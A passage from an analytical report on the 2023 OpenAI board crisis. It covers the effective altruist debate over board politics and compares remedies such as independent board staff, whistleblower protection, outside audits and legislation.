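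If the board had waited and never acted, it would most likely have been unhappy, kept its formal powers, and still not known what the company was doing. Altman would have remained chief executive, and the outside directors would have had to check whatever he told them. That would have been a poor outcome, but probably better for the safety side than what happened. The safety side would have had two votes when OpenAI chose new directors and decided on its restructuring, and could still have tried to dismiss Altman later with better evidence. But the public would have learned much less about him, so someone who thinks the seats were mainly for exposing problems could reasonably disagree.

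### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruists argued on the movement's forum about whether they should play politics better or play less of it. One commenter listed what he saw as their political moves. They had given OpenAI money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good reason to trust Altman. They had mostly avoided criticising the company, and Toner had even apologised for mildly criticising it in an academic paper. Then the directors had attacked Altman without warning or giving him a chance to defend himself. He wasn't sure what followed from this and asked what lessons others were drawing.

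The directors' lack of allies supports the view that they needed to be better at politics. They could have found out where Murati stood, got executives to put their complaints on record, and prepared for Altman's campaign. Another contributor drew a different lesson. Safety advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade trying to stay on good terms with OpenAI because they believed board seats would give them influence. He thought this strategy had failed badly and had led them to pass up useful work for fear of seeming hostile.

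Playing less politics would have meant criticising the company openly from the start. Open Philanthropy might have lost its seat, but critics outside the company would have kept their independence, and employees would have heard the concerns long before the dismissal. A third option in the debate was to act on principle in general and play politics well when it is unavoidable. That is probably the best advice, but it is hard to follow, because a director who criticises her company in public gives her opponents a reason to remove her, as happened with Toner.

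The first commenter also asked whether the movement had simply been in a weak position and done about as well as anyone could expect. Its position was certainly weak, with only two votes out of six, but the directors' handling of it is harder to defend, given how little they had prepared.

### Comparing the remedies

The proposals for making boards stronger, or making them matter less, would each have dealt with a different part of the crisis:

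| Remedy | What it might have changed in 2023 | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff for the board | The directors could have checked Altman's statements and Sutskever's memo | Managers can still withhold information |
| A public duty to explain | The staff would have heard specific reasons on the first day | A true explanation may not persuade them |
| Whistleblower protection | More employees might have spoken to the directors openly | Companies can give other reasons for firing someone |
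| Outside audit | The directors would have had another source on safety reviews | Auditors can't usually stop a release |
| Law | A move to Microsoft wouldn't have avoided the safety rules | Legislators are slow and may choose the wrong rules |

Giving the board independent staff would be the cheapest improvement. Two or three people with technical and legal training, whom the chief executive couldn't dismiss, could have read the safety reviews and interviewed the colleagues named in the memo. Their independence would matter as much as their number. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that, in companies owned by foundations, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards makes such separation difficult.

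A public duty to explain would require directors who dismiss a chief executive to give specific reasons, perhaps within two days. Directors would need some protection from lawsuits over statements made in good faith, or they would again give only a vague phrase. The duty should also cover the inquiry afterwards. The Decoder reports that Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI did not share the law firm's report inside or outside the company. Having to publish their reasons would also force directors to check beforehand whether they had any that outsiders would accept.

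A recent dispute shows why whistleblower protection is both useful and hard to design. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said the company had fired them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. A law could help by naming a regulator to whom employees may give confidential material, so nobody has to guess whether a warning counts as a leak.

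In SRF's interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said that AI companies should disclose what they do, how they make decisions and which risks they see. She also said they should let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. OODAloop reports that in a 2024 TED talk she proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, like the one used after plane crashes. An auditor could have told the directors about the test in India, so that they didn't have to rely on a remark in a hallway to learn of it. But an auditor whom managers choose and pay has a reason to stay on good terms with them, so the board or a regulator should choose the auditor.

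None of these four remedies would stop the staff from leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore discusses pay. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals over three years and fewer if it has accidents. It could also issue bonds that it needn't repay if it keeps its social commitments, and use the proceeds to pay cash to people who would otherwise want equity. But safety is hard to measure, some harm may appear only after the three years, and few investors would buy the bonds. A researcher who dislikes the conditions can also join a competitor that doesn't impose them.

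Of the proposals, only law could still apply when researchers change employers. If models have to pass the same tests at Microsoft as at OpenAI, researchers can't avoid those tests by moving to Microsoft. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that mission-minded directors at one or two companies do little good if competitors rush to take the opportunities they give up. Jotwell reports that Tallarita wants legal controls like those governments use against nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

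A national law would still leave companies free to move work abroad. Regulators, like the directors in 2023, would depend on companies for much of their information, so they would need audits and legal protection for employees who report problems. But unlike the directors, they wouldn't need the cooperation of a company's staff for a decision to stand, because employees who left for another company in the country would still be subject to the law.
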